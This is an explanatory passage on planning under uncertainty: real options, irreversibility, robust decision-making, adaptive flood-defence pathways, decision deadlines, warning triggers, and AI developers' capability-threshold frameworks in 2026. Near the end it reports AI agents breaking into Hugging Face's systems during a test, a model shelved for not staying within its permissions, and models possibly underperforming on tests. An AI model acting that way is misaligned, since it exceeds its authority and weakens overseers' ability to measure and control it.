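*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √( [(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*² )

Here *r* is the interest rate on a safe investment, and *σ* measures how much the project's value typically moves in a year. The cost of waiting, *δ*, is the yearly income the firm misses by not owning the project, as a share of the project's value. For an apartment building, that income would be the rent after expenses.

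Pindyck's standard case has *r* and *δ* at 4 percent and *σ* at 20 percent. The term with *r* − *δ* is then zero, so *β* is ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the firm should invest only when the project is worth twice its cost. If *σ* rises to 30 percent, the multiple rises to about 2.8, because there is more to learn by waiting. If *δ* rises to 8 percent instead, the multiple falls to about 1.4, because the firm gives up more by waiting. As *δ* increases further, the multiple approaches 1, which is the ordinary rule of investing whenever the benefits exceed the cost. A rival who might enter the market, or another reason to think the opportunity won't last, can have the same effect.

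A firm doesn't need to get the multiple exactly right. In the table, investing at 150 is as good as investing at 300, although 150 is much closer to the best value. McDonald (1998) found this pattern more generally in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, and concluded that waiting too long is usually better than investing too soon. In one of his cases the best multiple is 2.96, but a firm that used any multiple from 1.91 to 5.52 would get at least 90 percent of the option's value. Allowing the firm to recover half its investment by scrapping the project did not significantly change his conclusions.

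These results assume that the project's value changes by random percentages and does not tend to return to a normal level. McDonald notes that if it did, the range of good multiples would be narrower. The inputs are also much harder to find for a new technology. An oil company can estimate *σ* from past oil prices, but Pindyck notes that market prices may not help with a new product unrelated to any existing one. The firm can still use the formula if it picks its own discount rate, but it has no theory for determining the correct rate. For advanced AI, the rule is therefore more useful for judging what should raise or lower the required benefit than for calculating the exact multiple.

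### When better information does not favour caution

In the running example, a more accurate study makes waiting more attractive and leaves the value of deploying now unchanged. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that this holds for any all-or-nothing choice where one option is completely irreversible. If waiting was already the better choice, the prospect of better information can't make deploying now the better one. Epstein counted information as better only if everyone who might use it would be at least as well off with it.

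The result is less general when people can choose how large a step to take. Epstein considered a planner who can turn any amount of farmland into highways but can't turn highways back into farms. If the planner expects to learn more about which will be needed, they should pave less land now, as intuition suggests. But when Epstein looked at a person deciding how much to save and a firm deciding how much equipment to buy, he found that better information could raise or lower the amount chosen.

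For example, a hospital must decide today whether to build an extra ward, which costs 1 and takes a year. Next year it will decide whether to hire staff for the ward at a cost of 4. A staffed ward is worth 10 if there are enough patients and nothing otherwise. The chance of enough patients is 30 percent. If the hospital must hire before it knows how many patients will come, the staff will cost 4 and bring in 3 on average, so it won't hire them and shouldn't build the ward. If it will know the number of patients first, it will hire only if there are enough, so the ward is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, which is more than it costs to build. The prospect of better information therefore leads the hospital to spend money it can't get back.

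Epstein's general test is whether a slightly larger first step becomes more or less valuable, on average, when the decision maker expects more informative news. In the farmland case, an extra hectare left unpaved gives the planner more ways to respond to the news, as the ward does for the hospital.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the case for caution holds more widely than Epstein's work suggests. They ask whether better information moves people towards the choice that leaves them most flexible, which is not always the one that commits the least money. On this view the hospital fits the theory, because a hospital with a spare ward has more options than one without. This view seems more useful, but it means planners can't treat "spend less now" and "keep options open" as the same advice.

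Preferences can matter too. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied people who use a product that may turn out to be harmful. If these people expect science to improve, they might use less now to avoid damage they will regret, or they might use more because they will be better able to respond later. Gollier and colleagues found that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's *prudence*, roughly how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is enough to guarantee caution but is not necessary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper by Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), finds that caution does fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between years.

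The dispute matters most for decisions about scale, such as how many customers should get a new system this year. The prospect of better research next year favours a smaller release if a larger one would restrict what people can do with that research, but not if a larger one would help them use it.

### Options that people fail to use

An option is worth its calculated value only if people will use it when they should. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that managers often call a project an option when this condition doesn't hold. A financial option has a fixed price and an expiry date, and its holder can see whether it is worth using. But a company with a disappointing new technology can always try another market or redesign the product, so its managers can rarely prove that the project has failed and may keep paying for it long after they should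 have stopped.

This can change the answer in the running example. Suppose stopping costs 5, so deploying now appears to be worth 13. If there is only an even chance that the managers will stop a failing system, the expected cost of a failure is halfway between 5 and 15, or 10. Deploying now is then worth 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 11, and the company should wait. It should deploy now only if it is at least 75 percent sure that it would stop.

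Adner and Levinthal's criticism applies more strongly to abandoning a project than to delaying one. A company that hasn't deployed has no customers to disappoint and no team whose jobs depend on the system. But delay has a similar problem if the managers plan to deploy next year whatever the researchers find, in which case waiting is worth only 6.

### When nobody can supply the probabilities

All these calculations used a probability of 0.6 that the system will work. For a technology with few precedents, perhaps nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.3 or 0.9, and experts may disagree about which outcomes are even possible.

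People who disagree about the probability *p* that the system works can sometimes still agree on whether to wait. Deploying now is worth 35*p* − 12, and waiting for a perfect study is worth 20*p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is below 0.8. Someone who puts *p* at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.7 can therefore agree to wait. But if the study is only 80 percent accurate, the threshold falls to about 0.56. Someone who believes *p* is 0.5 should then wait and someone who believes it is 0.6 should deploy, and it is unlikely that anyone could estimate *p* precisely enough to tell these apart.

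*Robust decision-making* is a method for such cases, developed mainly by researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Planners start with some possible plans and look for the conditions under which each would fail, instead of agreeing on probabilities and then calculating the best plan. They use a computer model to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for simple descriptions of the failures, such as "this plan does badly if demand grows quickly and the new reservoir is late". They use these descriptions to improve the plans or design new ones, and test again. Finally, they compare the remaining plans and ask what someone would have to believe to prefer each one.

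Planners can judge a plan in several ways without probabilities. One is its *regret*, the difference between its result and the best result that any of the plans would have achieved in the same circumstances. Here are three plans for the company, if the study is perfect and stopping costs 5:

| Plan | Result if the system works | Result if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now with no way to stop | 23 | −12 | 12 |
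| Wait for the study | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Deploy now and stop if the news is bad | 23 | −2 | 2 |

Deploying with a way to stop has the smallest regret, and waiting has only slightly more. The planners would then vary the assumptions. If stopping costs more than 6, waiting has the smaller regret. If the study can be wrong, the company might wait for it, deploy a bad system anyway and lose 15. That would suggest a fourth plan, in which the company waits for the study and also prepares a way to stop. This plan costs more than either precaution alone, but it doesn't depend on the study being right. Robust decision-making often leads to plans like this, which people can adjust as they learn.

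The method was first used on climate policy in the 1990s, and planners have since applied it widely to water supply. It works best when people have many plans to choose from and the consequences are too complicated to follow without a model. If they know the probabilities well, calculating averages is simpler and usually better.

Robust decision-making still requires someone to judge which assumptions to vary and how far, and a plan can look robust only because nobody tested the case in which it fails. Comparing plans by regret also leaves out how likely each outcome is, so a very improbable disaster can determine the result. Planners who are confident that a disaster is improbable should take that into account, even if they can't give an exact probability.

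## Working out the latest date for a decision

A plan that people can adjust later helps only if they start adjusting it soon enough. Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's AI system will stop supporting it in 36 months. The agency would need a lead time of 18 months to install a replacement and train people to use it. It also wants a margin of 3 months in case something goes wrong. Its *latest decision date*, the last date on which it can choose a replacement and still have it ready, is then:

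latest decision date = date when present arrangements stop being good enough − lead time − margin = 36 − 18 − 3 = month 15

If the managers need 6 months to compare products and consult staff, they have to begin by month 9. A manager who has written only "support ends, month 36" in the diary could easily start two years too late.

The latest date is often not the best one. If a better product is already on sale and nobody expects to learn anything more, the agency should switch now. The calculation only shows how long the agency can wait before it loses the option to switch.

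### Finding where each measure stops working

Planners rarely know in advance when their present arrangements will fail. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning without that knowledge. Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, called an *adaptation tipping point*. For example, a sea wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. The planners then use climate scenarios to estimate when that will happen, which gives the wall's "sell-by date".

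If scientists revise their projections, the date changes but the half-metre threshold does not. This mattered in the Netherlands, where new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced planners to update every plan based on the old ones.

The date only has to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point that arrives after about 50 years on average, but might arrive after 40 or 60. If the next measure takes 15 years to build, planners who want to be ready in every scenario have to decide by year 25. If they rely on the average, they can wait until year 35.

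The next step is to work out which measures can follow which, and to draw the result like a metro map. Each measure is a line, the line ends where the measure stops working, and stations show where planners can change to another. In the paper's example, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible measures:

| Measure | How long it works | What can follow it |
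|---|---|---|
| A | At least 100 years in every scenario | Nothing needed |
| B | About 5 years | A, C or D |
| C | At least 100 years, except in scenario X | A, B or D, if scenario X arrives |
| D | At least 100 years in every scenario | Nothing needed |

A scorecard beside the map compares the cost and side effects of each route. B's drawback is that planners would soon have to pay for something else. It could still be worth its cost if A and D are very expensive and five years would be enough to learn whether scenario X is coming. The planners could then choose C without much risk.

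A measure can also become impossible for reasons unrelated to how well it works, just as houses on the route ended the council's chance of a railway. Planners therefore need to know which conditions each later measure depends on and the date by which someone has to protect them.

Haasnoot and colleagues used the method to plan long-term water management in the Rhine delta, where climate, politics, technology and the economy could all change. One choice there concerns the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the northern Netherlands with fresh water in dry summers. In 2008 a government committee advised raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres to store more water. In 2014 the government chose instead to let the level vary more, which provides some extra water in summer, and postponed the decision on a large permanent rise. The smaller step is cheaper and keeps the larger one available, unless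 building along the shore makes a higher lake too expensive.

The delta study shows that people can use the method on a real problem, but it can't show that the method improves results. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that proving a planning method works would require running a rival plan alongside it for comparison.

### The Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates across the river in east London that can close to keep out storm tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, it will probably stop giving enough protection by 2070. The agency, which manages flood defences in England, has seven options for what comes next. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits:

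- upgrade the existing barrier
- upgrade it later, and create four areas of marsh where flood water can go
- build a new barrier downstream at Long Reach
- build a new barrier further downstream at Gravesend Reach

The other three options are barriers with locks and a second set of gates, so they could close much more often. They cost too much to justify today, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whatever it chooses now. It has checked that both new barriers and the existing one could be converted, so none of the four cheaper options rules out having a barrier with locks later.

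The agency has also fixed how high each river wall must be at each stage, and moves only the deadlines when projections change. The Dutch planners wanted to separate conditions from dates in the same way.

Until 2023, the Environment Agency planned to choose an option by 2050. It then moved the deadline to 2040. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that this leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction begins. The new defences still had to be working by 2070, and the agency had not changed its estimate of when the barrier would fail. The decision was due ten years earlier because the agency had revised the lead time.

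The history of the original barrier supports the longer estimate. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that pressure to build it followed a catastrophic flood in 1953. The authorities chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984. Construction took only about a third of the 31 years between the flood and the opening.

Keeping several options open until 2040 also ties up land, because the agency will need rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. It wants to have the land secured by 2050, and is considering areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, in a region where land is in great demand. If four options are about equally good on average, the best reason not to pick one now and release the rest of the land is that later information could show which is best. For example, the marshes would work only if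 flood forecasts became more reliable, and the agency doesn't yet know whether they will.

The plan also includes regular checks on whether its dates are still right. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a review every five years and a full update every ten. The ten-year review, in 2021, found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated and that defences were deteriorating faster. On 6 August 2026, the agency added a summary of its 15-year review to the plan's main page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

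Later that month, The Greenwich Wire relayed a report in the Financial Times that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The reason was that its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. The latest decision dates, without any margin, are:

| New barrier needed by | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 30 years |
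|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

The top row shows the plan's old and new decision dates. If the officials are right about both the need and the 30 years, the Environment Agency has to choose by 2030 at the latest, and may already be too late. But the agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* gives 2030 only as the deadline for reviewing the options.

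These are newspaper accounts of what officials said, and the agency's named spokeswoman said only that the agency was assessing its options. Thirty years is also the upper end of the estimate. But a planner can't assume the project will be quick just because a quick one would still finish on time.

The agency can also try to make the existing barrier last longer. It needs to keep closures to an average of about 50 a year, so that engineers have time to maintain the gates. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) noted that the barrier was almost 40 years old and nearing its 200th closure. That is about five closures a year. The Financial Times reported that closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. The agency hopes to improve its tide forecasts by 2030, so that it closes the gates less often as a precaution, and it plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river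 floods from 2035.

Higher walls upstream would help more, because the agency could then let higher tides through. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising them from 2065 to 2050. If closures reach the limit in 2035, the new deadline is still 15 years too late for some of the walls.

### When the deadline is uncertain

Suppose the company from the running example has deployed its AI system, and its staff check the system's work. As customers give the system harder tasks, the staff will eventually be unable to catch its mistakes. This is equally likely to happen at any time from month 24 to month 60. The company could build a better monitoring system, which would take 18 months.

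If the company decides in month *t*, the new monitoring will be ready in month *t* + 18. For decisions between month 6 and month 42, the chance that this is too late is:

(*t* + 18 − 24) / 36 = (*t* − 6) / 36

| Company decides in | Monitoring ready in | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 0 |
| Month 9.6 | Month 27.6 | 10% |
| Month 24 | Month 42 | 50% |

If the company accepts a 10 percent chance of being late, it has to decide by month 9.6. If it plans on the median date for failure, month 42, it can wait until month 24 but has a 50 percent chance of being late. Planning on the median makes sense only if being late does little harm, though it can seem like a neutral choice.

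Now suppose the monitoring takes 30 months to build. To have it ready by month 27.6, the company should have decided 2.4 months ago. If it starts today, it has a 17 percent chance of being late. It could accept that, find a faster way to build the monitoring, or make its present checks last longer. For example, if keeping the system away from the hardest tasks made the whole range 2.4 months later, the chance would fall back to 10 percent. The Environment Agency does much the same when it saves the barrier for larger floods.

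The acceptable chance of being late should depend on how much being late would cost. In the running example, a failure cost $15 million. With an 18-month lead time, each month of delay after month 6 adds 1/36 to the chance of being late, which is an expected loss of about $420,000. If a month's delay saves the company only $100,000, it should decide by month 6, and a 10 percent risk of being late is too high. This assumes the company loses the full $15 million however late it is. If being a month late did only a little damage, the company could wait somewhat longer.

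Uncertainty about the lead time also makes the latest decision date earlier. Suppose the monitoring is equally likely to take 12 months or 24. The average is still 18, but the company now has to decide by month 7.2 to keep the risk of being late at 10 percent, because the work has a 20 percent chance of being late if it takes 24 months and no chance if it takes 12.

### The slowest part of the plan

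Planners are most likely to get the date wrong by overlooking the part that takes longest. Suppose the company's new monitoring needs software, trained staff and an agreement with customers to share their records. The company can work on all three at once, but the monitoring is no use until all of them are ready.

| Part | Lead time | Latest start for a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 months | Month 21.6 |
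| Trained staff | 12 months | Month 15.6 |
| Agreement with customers | 30 months | 2.4 months ago |

The total lead time is 30 months. The company's engineers have built similar software before and can probably estimate those 6 months quite well. But perhaps nobody there has negotiated an agreement like this, so the plan may contain a guess at how long it will take, or leave it out because it isn't anyone's job. The software estimate is then the most carefully studied, even though it has the least effect on the date.

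London's flood defences have a similar problem. Building a barrier is difficult, and the river walls also have to be raised. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) says the defences along the Thames have more than 3,000 riverbank owners. ICE members discussed with agency staff whether the work would need new legislation, perhaps a special bill like those used for major railways. Parliament took more than three years to pass the bill for the first phase of the HS2 railway.

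The agency has already made one correction of this sort. In 2023 it raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream wall upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Because the walls must be finished by 2040, the latest date to start planning moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030. These dates don't include any time for construction, which would make them earlier still.

Planners can reduce this risk by studying the slowest part first, and often by starting it early. The company could open talks with its customers today at little cost and without promising to build anything. It could then wait until month 24 to start the software without delaying the project, because the talks will take until month 30.

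### Planning for AI without an agreed date

Forecasts of advanced AI vary far more widely than the company's range of 24 to 60 months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform humans at every possible task without help. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060. For the similar-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date in the 2023 survey was 2116. In 2026, informed people still disagree about whether such AI is a few years or several decades away.

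Laws and treaties take a long time to make compared with the time available before the nearer dates. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, though most of its duties were to apply only later. If another law took three to four years, a government that wanted it in force by 2027 would have had to propose it in about 2023, while a government planning for 2047 could wait until about 2043. The 2027 and 2047 dates come from the same forecast, and the choice between them depends only on how much risk of being late the government accepts.

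Treaties vary more in how long they take. The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer took effect less than a year and a half after countries adopted it in 1987, though they had already agreed on a general convention. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, and it took effect only in 1997. The comprehensive ban on nuclear tests that countries adopted in 1996 is still not in force.

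Faced with forecasts this wide, planners may be tempted to choose the date they find most convincing and plan for that. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 for planning across a broad range of arrival dates instead. A simplified case shows why this can lead to different decisions. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 10 or 20 years, and that a government could prepare an emergency plan in 1 year, a law in 4 and a treaty with inspections in 12. The latest starting dates are:

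| | AI arrives in year 3 | AI arrives in year 10 | AI arrives in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | Year 2 | Year 9 | Year 19 |
| Law | Too late | Year 6 | Year 16 |
| Treaty | Too late | Too late | Year 8 |

A government that plans only for AI arriving in year 3 will write the emergency plan and give up on the law and the treaty. If AI then takes 20 years, the government will have wasted the time it had for a treaty. A government that plans only for year 20 has no reason to start anything before year 8, so it will have no emergency plan if AI arrives in year 3. A government that considers all three dates will write the emergency plan by year 2, start on the law by year 6 and start on the treaty by year 8. It may not have finished all three when AI arrives, but it will have finished whatever could have been ready by then.

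The exact years in the table shouldn't be taken too seriously. With a smooth range of arrival dates, each year of delay in starting the treaty would raise the chance of the treaty being late, so the government would have more reason to begin early. A government that can afford only one measure must also weigh how likely each is to be ready and how much it would help. It might reasonably choose the emergency plan even if it thinks the technology is more likely to arrive late.

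The date when AI can do everything may also be the wrong deadline, because present arrangements could fail much sooner. If a law is meant to stop companies from releasing systems that help people attack power grids, its deadline is the date when a system can first give that help, even if the system still can't do many other tasks. Planners should therefore work out a separate date for each protection, just as the Environment Agency has different deadlines for the barrier and the walls.

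The slowest part of an international agreement on AI may be verification, which is how countries check that the others are keeping their promises. Scientists from several countries began working together in 1976 on how to detect underground nuclear tests from their vibrations, twenty years before the test ban existed. The equivalent for AI might be equipment that shows what a data centre's chips are being used for without revealing trade secrets. No treaty has yet relied on such equipment, so any estimate of its lead time is largely a guess. Governments could pay for the research now, before they agree on when advanced AI will arrive or whether they want a treaty at all.

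## Choosing warning signs and committing to act on them

Planners can agree on what to watch even if they disagree about when a technology will arrive. A *signpost* is an indicator they watch to learn which future is arriving, and a *trigger* is the value of that indicator at which they have agreed to take a particular action. For example, a flood agency might watch the average rate of sea level rise over the past ten years and agree to start raising its dikes if the rate reaches 10 millimetres a year.

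### What makes a good signpost

The company whose staff check its AI system's work needs 18 months to build better monitoring, and doesn't know when the staff will stop catching the system's mistakes. A rise in customer complaints would come too late to be a useful warning sign, because customers complain only after mistakes have got past the staff, and the company would then still need 18 months to build the monitoring.

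Instead, the company could plant known mistakes in the system's output every month and record how many the staff catch. Suppose they catch 95 percent today, the share falls by half a percentage point a month, and the checks stop being good enough at 80 percent. The trigger is then:

trigger = level at which checks fail + monthly fall × lead time = 80 + 0.5 × 18 = 89 percent

The staff's score will fall to 89 percent in month 12 and to 80 percent in month 30, just as the new monitoring is ready. A manager who set the trigger at 85 percent because the gap looked comfortable would act eight months late. If the score fell by one point a month, the trigger would be 98 percent, and the company would already have passed it.

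Planted mistakes make a good signpost because the company can measure the result, the result changes early enough to give the company the lead time it needs, and it bears on the decision. The number of new AI papers each month is just as easy to measure, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to replace its checks.

Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, set out a framework for detecting such signals early, based on the Dutch government's programme for flood safety and fresh water. They add that a signpost should rarely give false alarms or miss real changes, that the people who have to act should find it convincing, and that it should fit the way their institutions make decisions. Their method has five steps:

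1. List the plan's key decisions and the assumptions it depends on.
2. Ask which developments would call for each decision or undermine an assumption.
3. Choose indicators of those developments.
4. Test whether each indicator would give a timely and reliable signal.
5. Pick a combination that will also convince the people responsible.

The most convincing warning signs are often the slowest to appear. Flood damage would persuade almost any minister, but serious floods are rare, and damage also depends on how much people have built near the water. Global average sea level should show a change earlier than measurements on the Dutch coast, because it varies less by chance.

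Haasnoot and colleagues estimated how much time the choice of warning sign can save by simulating a future with strong warming. In half of the simulated records, a trend in the yearly shortage of rain became clear between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow gave a signal only around 2035 to 2045. Planners who watched only the rivers could therefore lose about ten years of lead time.

They also suggest that planners respond differently to weak and strong signals. A trend might count as a strong signal if it had less than a 5 percent chance of appearing when nothing had changed, and as a weak one if that chance were as high as 25 percent. A weak signal may justify research or preparation, while building a large dike normally requires a strong one. The Dutch programme followed this approach when it saw signs that the sea might rise faster than in its scenarios, commissioning more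 research but leaving its construction plans unchanged.

### Where to set the trigger

Suppose that acting needlessly costs 1 and failing to act when action is needed costs 20. If *p* is the probability that action is needed, acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not acting has an expected cost of 20*p*. Planners should act when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. In general, they should act when:

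*p* > cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

The trigger is low here only because one mistake is much worse than the other. In the running example, where the losses are closer, a company loses 20 if it withholds a good system in the second year and 15 if it deploys a bad one. It should therefore withhold the system only if the probability of failure is above 20/35, or 57 percent.

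The rule applies once the latest decision date has arrived. Before then, planners may do better to wait for another reading.

Testing for warning signs also leads to more false alarms than most people expect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI systems have a dangerous capability. A test flags 18 of these and, by mistake, 98 of the 980 harmless systems. Adding safeguards to a harmless system does 1 unit of harm, and leaving them off a dangerous one does 20.

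| Policy | Harmless systems with safeguards | Dangerous systems without them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to every system | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Add safeguards to none | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Add safeguards to those the test flags | 98 | 2 | 138 |

Following the test is by far the cheapest policy, even though 98 of its 116 alarms are false, because a flagged system has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, well above 5 percent. But after five false alarms, staff may ignore the next one. They are less likely to conclude that the test is broken if planners tell them in advance how many false alarms to expect.

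### Testing a trigger before relying on it

Planners can estimate how well a trigger will work before they adopt it. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, did this with a computer model. For each possible trigger value, they calculated the chance of a false alarm, in which the signpost passes the trigger under present conditions, and the chance of a missed alarm, in which it stays below the trigger when conditions have become bad enough to require action.

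Raising the trigger value reduces false alarms but causes more misses. A signpost is good enough if some range of trigger values keeps both low. Otherwise, planners need a better signpost, or should take a robust measure now instead of planning to adapt later.

The test case was the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. The Dutch standard allows it to fail once in 10,000 years on average. In the study, planners would decide around 2050 whether to change the renovated dam. They would raise it if the risk of failure had reached 1 in 5,000 years, or remove part of its outer core and use the space for nature if the risk had fallen to 1 in 12,000. The risk depended on how fast the sea rose and how strong storm surges became.

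The average rate of sea level rise over ten years was an excellent signpost for a faster-rising sea, but nearly useless for stronger storms, which could have made the dam unsafe while barely changing the readings. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, worked for both dangers. With this signpost, the total cost of mistakes was lowest when the trigger was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres.

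The highest water level each year could not reliably show that the risk had fallen to 1 in 12,000, probably because that is close to the present standard. Adding measurements from four neighbouring stations helped but still left a noticeable risk of error. The improvement may be smaller than estimated, because the calculation treated the stations as independent even though a single storm can raise the water at all five.

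These results depend on how accurately the model represents the dam and the storms, and they can't show whether a government would act when the water reached 2.5 metres. Raso and colleagues also note that choosing a signpost is mostly a technical matter, while choosing its trigger is partly political. Taxpayers across the country may pay for a false alarm, but the people behind the dam would suffer most if a real danger went undetected.

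### Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to its models in 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI adds a capability to this list only if, among other criteria, the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

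The framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer used it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies more on written arguments about risk. The table compares one threshold from each company.

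| | OpenAI: Critical level for cyberattacks | Anthropic: automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What would cross it | A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Models that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |
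| Who judges | A group of company leaders recommends, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models |
| What must follow | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A published risk report, with outside review if the company has cut important information from it; a delay only in certain competitive situations |

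One of OpenAI's thresholds shows why the timing of a warning sign matters. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. OpenAI's leading indicator is that the model is a better research scientist than any human. Its lagging indicator is that, for several months in a row, the model produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks. At that speed, the company would have built about three new generations before three months of evidence confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold.

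### What happened to the thresholds in 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped that promise, mainly because it feared that rivals with weaker protections would continue if it paused alone. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. In April it added that it might pause in other situations, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

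OpenAI first used its Critical level in practice in August. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

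The company was also responding to an accident in July, when some of its other AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

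On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer. OpenAI also judged that its new safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

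The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. The company acted while the evidence was still uncertain, as it should when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. But it was still designing and installing the necessary protections after it received the warning. Its framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, yet it paused only some of the work. Whether that complied with the rule depends on whether its existing controls were good enough, which OpenAI itself judged. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, so other safeguards had to deal with the rest.

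OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September. It also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on 18 November. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Capability thresholds don't measure this kind of behavior. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release.

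### When a signpost stops working

A test can become too easy to measure the best models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2026 the best models reached the limit of its set of tasks, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have said whether a model was at 20 or 60. Building longer tasks takes time, so people who rely on a test need to start building its replacement before models reach its limit.

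OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100 percent on a public test of how well models exploit known software flaws. The company also worried that the model might have seen material from the test during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

A model might also perform worse in a test than in real use, whether or not anyone intended it. In such cases, OpenAI's framework recommends using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, or assuming a cautious upper limit on them.

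Sometimes people can't agree on what they are trying to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose AI tools make research twice as fast, but a shortage of computer chips slows overall progress back to its old speed. The July version would not count this as a doubling in the speed of progress, because Anthropic reasons that the old trend might continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but the speed could jump when the shortage ended, leaving little time to prepare.

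OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests common thresholds that all developers could share, based on *perplexity* (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests. A developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models before going beyond the first threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the proposal to 30 November and says it builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

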